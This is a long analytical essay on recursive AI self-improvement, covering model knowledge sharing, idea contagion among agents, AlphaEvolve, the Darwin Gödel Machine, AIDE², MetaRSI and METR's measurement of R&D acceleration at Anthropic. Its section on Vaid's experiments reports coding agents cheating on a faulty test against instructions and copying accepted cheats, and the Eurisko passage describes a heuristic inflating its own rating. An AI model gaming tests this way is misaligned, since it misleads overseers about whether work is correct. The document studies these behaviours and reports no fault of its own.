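In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded what they had. After a single verification step in the third round, the revisions began adding more new information again. This is encouraging, but ten rounds provide little evidence of how often a system would need such a check over years of self-improvement.

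Chen and colleagues describe another failure, which is harder to notice because every score the loop tracks keeps rising. Even with reliable checks and varied problems, a loop can keep working on a question that is no longer worth answering.

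## How what one system learns spreads to others

When one copy of a model learns something useful, its developer can pass it on to the others. If one copy works out how to repair a fault that none of them could repair before, sending the method to a million copies can raise the number of repairs a millionfold. The best copy is still no better than it was before the method was shared. It improves further only if the million copies find things that one copy would have missed or found much later.

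The spread of what one system learns to others matters to a feedback loop because, as Chen and colleagues point out, improvement in automated AI research compounds across systems rather than within one.

### Weights, averages, answers and messages

Copying a model's weights passes on everything it has learnt, including its faults. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a 10-gigabit connection would transfer the file in 40 minutes. Finding the chips to run it is harder. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier version, Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

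Copies of a model can also pool what they learn separately. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical models that each study different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to learn from its own data, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. The copies end up identical, and each has learnt something from all the data.

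Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that copies of a digital system share knowledge much faster than people do. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. The blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk non-stop for about 530 to 810 years to convey a trillion bits.

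The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Many of those trillion bits are redundant or noise, while a well-informed listener can learn a great deal from a short sentence. Averaging also requires models with the same design and closely related weights, because the same connection has a different function in an unrelated model. And a thousand copies that all study the same page have only that page's content to share.

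A developer who cannot access a model's weights can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The two models can have quite different designs, but the second model learns only what the answers reveal.

Messages work between any two systems that share a language, but they lose the most information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models.

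### When something spreads and when it stops

Whether an idea spreads through a population of agents depends on how many others each adopter meets and how likely they are to adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. If each meeting passes on an idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each adopter meets more than 1/p others.

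If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of adopting an idea when it meets an adopter, and each adopter meets 15 others, each adoption leads to 0.75 more on average. The idea then stops spreading after about four agents have adopted it, by the same sum as in the microphone loop. With 30 meetings, each adoption leads to 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round adds about 58 new adopters.

Growth slows as adopters meet more agents that already have the idea. Once a third of the population has it, each new adopter passes it to only one other on average, and after that the number of new adopters falls. In a large population that mixes freely, the idea eventually reaches about 58 per cent of agents.

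The calculation assumes that the idea stays the same, but ideas often changed when Papadopoulos and colleagues passed them along chains of up to ten agents. They wiped each agent's working memory between sessions, so an idea survived only in the files the agent had written. Some ideas kept spreading after losing their content. One began as a claim that the agents' autonomy depended on American technological civilisation and ended as a note that they ran on a certain type of processor and operating system. Ideas that included an instruction to copy them word for word survived better. A skill passed on by description could presumably decay in the same way, even as more agents claimed to have it.

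It also assumes that every contact has the same chance of success. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) instead reports an S-shaped adoption curve, and finds that beliefs spread further in networks where an agent's neighbours are also connected to each other. Beliefs were also harder to dislodge than to prevent, so correcting an error after it has spread may take much more effort than stopping it early.

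### Cheating passes from agent to agent

Bad habits spread between systems in the same ways as discoveries. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models, registering the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests. An agent could act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

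Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Four per cent cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in it.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents apparently took the acceptance label as permission, but the record also showed them working code.

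The models' weights never changed, so the habit of cheating lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit might last much longer if a developer trained the next model on accepted work that included cheats, but Vaid did not test this.

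Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

Copying can't explain all of that. Only six agents in each network, about 3 per cent of those being tested, could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most of the first 11 per cent must have cheated without an example. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them, since it raised cheating from zero to 14 per cent in a separate experiment. On the networks' other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent may partly reflect which problem the agents had. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because Vaid controlled what each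 agent saw.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Honest warnings also spread. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated.

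### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Developers run thousands of agents at once in the hope of finding something that no single agent would have found in the same time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is at most about 100 years of work for one agent running day and night, since some agents joined during the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

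If each step of the work had depended on the one before, 10,000 agents would have been no faster than one. A search for the right approach is much easier to divide among agents. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right approach in four days. If 10,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If they think so alike that they make only 100 different attempts between them, the chance is 1 per cent.

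Copies of a model tend to make similar choices. When Anthropic set 30 agents to work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

To keep its agents from doing the same thing, OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that asked for a proof and gave others versions that asked for a disproof. It also encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups.

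The most important transfer came from an easier problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, equivalent to seven months of work by one agent, to show that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can also break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution, which became the starting point for thousands of agents and led to further discovery.

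The amount of wasted work is much harder to estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each. Most of that cannot have ended up in the proof, though some of it will have ruled out approaches that other agents could then skip. If the exponent for duplicated work in Jones's equation were 0.75, 10,000 agents would have made progress only as fast as 1,000 agents with no overlap. But OpenAI reported no comparison run with fewer agents or without the exchange of insights, so we cannot determine the exponent from its account.

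Anthropic compared agents that shared a forum with agents that worked independently in a search for security flaws in software. The 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens and could choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at similar rates per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the main benefit of coordination in this test was probably that agents could choose where to look and specialise.

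### Do the gains leak or stay put?

OpenAI set thousands of agents to work after hearing a rumour, without any details, that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI denies having seen their work but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

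Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a debate in late 2008 in which a central question was how quickly such gains reach rivals. Hanson expected AI projects to trade with one another, copy one another's methods and settle on common standards, as other industries do. He thought that no project would then get far ahead and that the whole economy would accelerate together. Yudkowsky thought that one system could pull away from the rest, because its improvements to its own design might be useless to a system built differently.

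Yudkowsky later sharpened the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country has not moved further and further ahead of the rest. His answer was that ideas cross borders, and countries that are behind can easily import them. Humans, by contrast, moved far ahead of chimpanzees because the genetic changes that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees. The dispute is then about whether improvements in AI spread more like ideas or more like genes.

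So far they have behaved more like ideas. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the ECI. By the calibration described earlier, 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much training compute.

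Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions, which developers cannot train for directly. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. All these figures exclude unreleased systems. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI says the model that solved Navier–Stokes was significantly more capable than its public GPT-6 Astra.

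A short lag does not prove that gains spread from one developer to another, because rivals could be making the same discoveries independently. American companies accuse Chinese ones of catching up through distillation. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after the Americans had tightened their defences, and reports that Moonshot credits K3's advance to its own architecture. This is a fair answer to the claim that distillation explains everything, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed before. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it would have kept whatever K3 had gained that way.

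The record so far favours Hanson, but the size of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as on the lag in days. The table shows how large a three-month lead would be if algorithmic efficiency doubled at different speeds.

| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's efficiency relative to a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
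| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

Hanson could therefore be right about the present and Yudkowsky about a later period of much faster growth, even if gains take just as long to spread in both. The gap would widen unless rivals copied faster as the leader sped up. Downloading published weights takes very little time, but a rival that has to train its own model on the leader's answers still needs time for the training run.

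Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Developers who give their models' weights away have less access to this feedback, because much of it goes to whoever is running the copies.

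## Programs that improve themselves

Compilers were improving themselves long before anyone trained a language model. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions to run faster. Because a compiler is a program, an engineer can use it to translate its own source code.

Suppose an old, simple compiler translates the source code of a new optimising one. The result, version 1, contains all the new optimisations but runs slowly because the old compiler built it, taking 60 minutes to translate a large program. Version 1 then translates its own source code to produce version 2, which needs only 40 minutes. Version 2 does the same to produce version 3, which also needs 40 minutes. Versions 2 and 3 are identical because versions 1 and 2 apply the same rules to the same source code. The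 developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, build it three times in this way and treat any difference between the second and third versions as a sign of a fault.

The compiler became faster at its task but found no optimisation that it had missed before. For improvements to build on one another, a program has to become better at making improvements, not only at its task. Zhang and colleagues use an existing distinction between "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, and "strong" self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

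The fairest way to test whether a new improver is better than the old one is to give both the same starting program and the same budget, and see which improves it more. A higher task score is a poor substitute for this comparison. *What Improves, Who Drives It* cites a study in which an agent's current score could differ from how productive its descendants were.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

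The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat took up this problem in the 1970s. His program AM explored mathematics using fixed heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting idea. It started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers and then primes, but after that it found less and less of interest. Lenat attributed this decline to AM's heuristics, which suited sets but not number theory, and to its inability to write new ones.

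Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980 as the successor to his program AM, could modify its own heuristics. It stored them in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could edit, combine or rate others. Its best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, where it helped Lenat design the fleet that won the 1981 American championship. Lenat and Eurisko won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat checked the results each morning and steered the search, and he credited himself with 60 per cent of the first win.

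Eurisko also showed how such a loop can go wrong. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it.

Eurisko stalled because it could not design a suitable notation for each new field itself. A small random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it, but Lenat had written Eurisko's concepts and rules in a notation where small changes often produced another sensible rule. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) gave this notation much of the credit for the programs' results. Lenat concluded that a program needed far more knowledge of the world before it could go on learning, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Eurisko did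 rewrite some of the heuristics it used to improve itself, but Lenat never published a comparison of how well the old and new ones did that job, so it is hard to say how much the recursion contributed.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of the machine works on its task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, surroundings, goal and entire code. The machine switches to a new program once it proves that switching now will achieve more of the goal, on average, than running the present program and continuing the search.

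The proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting, because continuing the search could lead to a better rewrite later. The new program can also contain a new proof searcher, and the theorem takes into account everything that searcher will do. The machine therefore needs no separate check that its improver has improved, or that the improver of the improver has.

Such proofs exist for modest changes, such as a compiler's optimisations, which leave a program's output the same. They are much harder to get for changes that might make a system more capable. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help one AI coding agent and hinder another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to derive which will happen. The paper also proves that, even with perfect axioms, no general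 procedure can decide for every rewrite whether it is an improvement. A real Gödel machine would probably keep searching for a proof and never change its own code.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

The systems of 2025 and 2026 test changes to programs instead of proving that the changes help. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a database of programs that solve a problem with varying success. In each round, it puts some of the better programs into a prompt for Google's Gemini models, which generate changes to the code. A fast model generates many changes, and a stronger model adds fewer but better ones. An evaluator then runs and scores each new program, and the score determines whether later prompts will include it. The user typically writes the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), so AlphaEvolve works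 only on problems for which somebody can write one.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one search made an important kernel in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Another search found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

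The kernel result is an example of feedback, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and reduced the time needed to train the model behind its own successor. But the two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent, and the actual saving is about a day in a three-month run. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to roughly half a per cent more research effort.

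AlphaEvolve's developers have said that the rate of improvement is still moderate and that each cycle of self-improvement takes months. A single search may run for thousands of rounds, but these improve a kernel rather than AlphaEvolve itself. Only one cycle of self-improvement has been reported, which is too few to show a trend, and nobody has published a comparison of how well AlphaEvolve searched before and after it.

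### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes from a team at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, and it keeps the model underneath frozen. It starts with a deliberately simple agent that can do two things, run commands and edit whole files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.
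2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive exists because a change that lowers the score may still lead to a better agent later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

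After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On the tasks used in the run from Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also repeated the process with parts of it switched off.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
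| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |

The third row comes closest to the test. In that version the original agent did all the rewriting, so no improvement in rewriting could feed back. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and its progress soon tapered off. The 11-point difference is evidence that the modified agents were better at modifying agents. About 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did the rewriting.

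Unequal spending weakens this evidence, though. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the comparison run cost about $10,000. Both produced 80 agents, but better agents tended to use the model more heavily, for instance by attempting a task several times and choosing the best answer. The original agent cost less per point of improvement, about $530 against $730. The comparison run's progress had flattened, so spending another $12,000 on it might not have helped, but nobody tested this.

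The improvements also transferred unevenly. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. When the team moved the best Polyglot agent to other models, it beat the starting agent by only about one point. Human engineers had already made the same discoveries, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it. These changes brought the agent level with the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked, which people had designed. The team leaves open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

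### Automated research loops

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a much simpler loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better, and then tries another. Karpathy reported that about 700 experiments over two days produced roughly 20 useful changes, which together cut the time to train a larger model to a set standard by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

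Programmers liked it because it was short and worked overnight. It is not recursive self-improvement, because the agent running the experiments is a different and far more capable model than the one it trains. Making the small model train 11 per cent faster does not improve the agent. The process would become recursive only if the agent's developer used the changes to train the agent's successor.

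AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, tries to improve the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system then grades the rewritten agent on data that agent could not see while working, and keeps the rewrite if it beats the best grade so far. The fixed budget avoids the problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison, because an agent cannot raise its grade by spending more.

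In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and sent the model a full history of its attempts. The final agent switches between five approaches and sends a short summary instead. The summary made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller, which allowed more attempts.

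Did the gains hold up? The system kept two rewrites in the first six steps and only five in the other 93. Tests on four outside benchmarks point the same way:

| Benchmark | Start | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
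| Machine-learning research code | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

Only the first row improved measurably after step 47. These outside tests deserve more weight than the grade. The seven rewrites that were kept raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, not much more than the differences that Srikanth and colleagues attribute to noise. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that had failed every case in a task whenever a single case failed, so part of the rise may come from the corrected scoring.

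Weco's own agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so the better research agent produced by the seven improvements had not improved anything itself. The team tested whether it could in what it calls an ignition test. It put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. Both rewrote the same starting agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for Weco's, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied.

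The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while Weco's agent took about 40. This would be a large gain in the speed of improvement if it held up, but three runs of each agent are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### A revised improver that did better

The clearest positive result in the surveys of 2026 comes from MetaRSI-v1, which has a wider reach than the other systems. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) let it produce new training data from its own attempts, edit the scaffold around the model, and train the model's weights. A scheduler chooses which of these to do next and can rewrite the instructions for each. After each round, or "term", a further level revises the scheduler. The same model does all of this, so no stronger model is teaching it.

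*What Improves, Who Drives It* compares two versions of the same system, one continued with the revised improver and the other with the original, on matched budgets. In the second term, the revised improver gained 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7.

The system passed because the revision made it better at improving, by nearly half in the second term. But the gains per term fell on both paths. The revised improver's lead also grew more slowly over time, by 2.3 points in the second term and 3.2 in all the other terms combined. The matched budgets exclude the cost of revising the improver, which the researchers counted separately, so the figures do not show whether the revision was worth the money.

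The tests covered programming and science questions with definite answers. Tan and colleagues classified 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent also rely on targets that a machine can check.

### Recursion without a runaway

| System | Turns | What stayed fixed | Time or cost | Gains per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | One, through Gemini's training | The evaluators | Months | Only one turn |
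| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 new agents | The model, the tests, the rules for choosing parents | Two weeks, $22,000 | About 0.4 points on average |
| *autoresearch* | About 700 experiments | The agent doing the research | Two days | No gain returns to the agent |
| AIDE² | 99 rewrites, 7 kept | The models, the outer agent, the budget per task | Eight days | Successes became rarer |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Five terms | The final tests | Equal budgets, not counting revisions of the improver | Fell |

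A program can improve the part of itself that makes improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine and MetaRSI-v1 both give evidence of this modest form of recursion. These experiments also hold most outside inputs fixed, which industry-wide graphs do not, so they offer a rare chance to look for runaway growth. When experiments record several rounds of self-improvement, the gains usually shrink from one round to the next.

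As with chess ratings, though, the pattern depends partly on the scale. Most of these scores have a maximum, so an agent that halves its failures on every turn gains fewer points each time. A better measure would be the time or money each improver needs to produce an equally good successor. The comparison of 20 steps with 40 in the ignition test comes closest to that.

The frozen model is a stronger reason to expect these loops to stall. Ord predicted that an agent rewriting its scaffold would make some gains and then run out of them, and AIDE² roughly fits that prediction. Its gains were sizeable in the programming contests, where the final scaffold lifted Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, above the much stronger Claude Fable 5 running in the starting scaffold. But in the machine-learning contests, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. If better models benefit less from clever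 scaffolds, a gain from one turn of the loop may be partly lost when the next model arrives, instead of adding to that model's improvements.

AlphaEvolve and MetaRSI-v1 are not limited to a frozen model, because AlphaEvolve makes training more efficient and MetaRSI-v1 trains the weights directly. A runaway would need a series of models in which each builds the next with the same amount of resources, and neither system has produced one. It would also need tests that keep up with the models as they improve. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all of the papers in their survey improve a system against a fixed outside standard. Such a loop can't improve a system beyond what the standard can measure, however good the improver becomes.

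Srikanth and colleagues write that a firm answer to the ignition test would need more runs and a full set of outside benchmarks for the agent at the end of each one. They found this too expensive, even for the small version of the experiment.

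## Acceleration measured inside AI companies

AI companies run a full-sized version of that experiment whenever they use one model to help build the next. They hold nothing else constant while they do it, because staff, chips and budgets grow between models too. People cite figures from these companies in support of three claims of very different strength:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up is itself growing.
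3. The growth would continue if the company added no more people or chips.

Only the third claim concerns runaway growth or self-sustaining acceleration.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough attempt to measure AI's effect in 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and did the work of two or three full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

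METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the past year contained about two years of progress at the old rate. The interval does not include uncertainty about the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other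 companies' models.

A single unusually good model can also be mistaken for a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and one very large model adds an extra 10. The index rises 20 points that year, then 10 the next. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, which leaks placed in a new tier of larger models. If extra compute explained the jump, progress might return to a slower pace with later models.

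Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, which had inside access, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but argues that unreleased internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result surprised some close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

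METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the original, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still do essential work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

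Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same document, the central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

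The assessment is good evidence for the first claim. On the second, it shows that the pace was higher after October 2025 than before, but comparing two periods cannot show whether the pace kept rising during the later one.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

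First, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to supply half, doubling total progress means raising the algorithmic contribution from 0.5 to 1.5, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens the range to 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

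Second, algorithmic progress needs experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that compute for experiments has followed its earlier trend. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and keep progress steady. At double the pace, that difficulty rises faster while hiring continues much as before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required speed-up would be perhaps tenfold.

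A tenfold acceleration here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast. That is worth much more than a staff ten times as large, because people on a larger staff would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

The result depends mostly on the second step. The square root comes from setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, σ, to exactly 1, and other values give very different answers. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, with equal weights on labour and compute, and keeps compute on its old path.

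| σ | Labour speed-up needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |
| 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour would not quite double the pace. If experiments are that hard to replace, either AI did not cause the acceleration by speeding up labour alone or Anthropic was also running more experiments than its old trend would have allowed.

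Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the benefit of the company's internal models at about twelvefold. The estimate is also relevant to the second claim, because it implies that AI's help must have grown even if progress only held steady at the doubled pace. But this is an inference from the model of research, not a separate measurement.

### Who gets the credit for extra experiments

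METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but AI companies also use chips to run experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for the compute used in experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The argument uses an equation from Greenblatt:

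software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company raises research compute by the same factor, software progress rises K-fold. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that rise and compute for 45 per cent. Multiplying labour's share by METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI.

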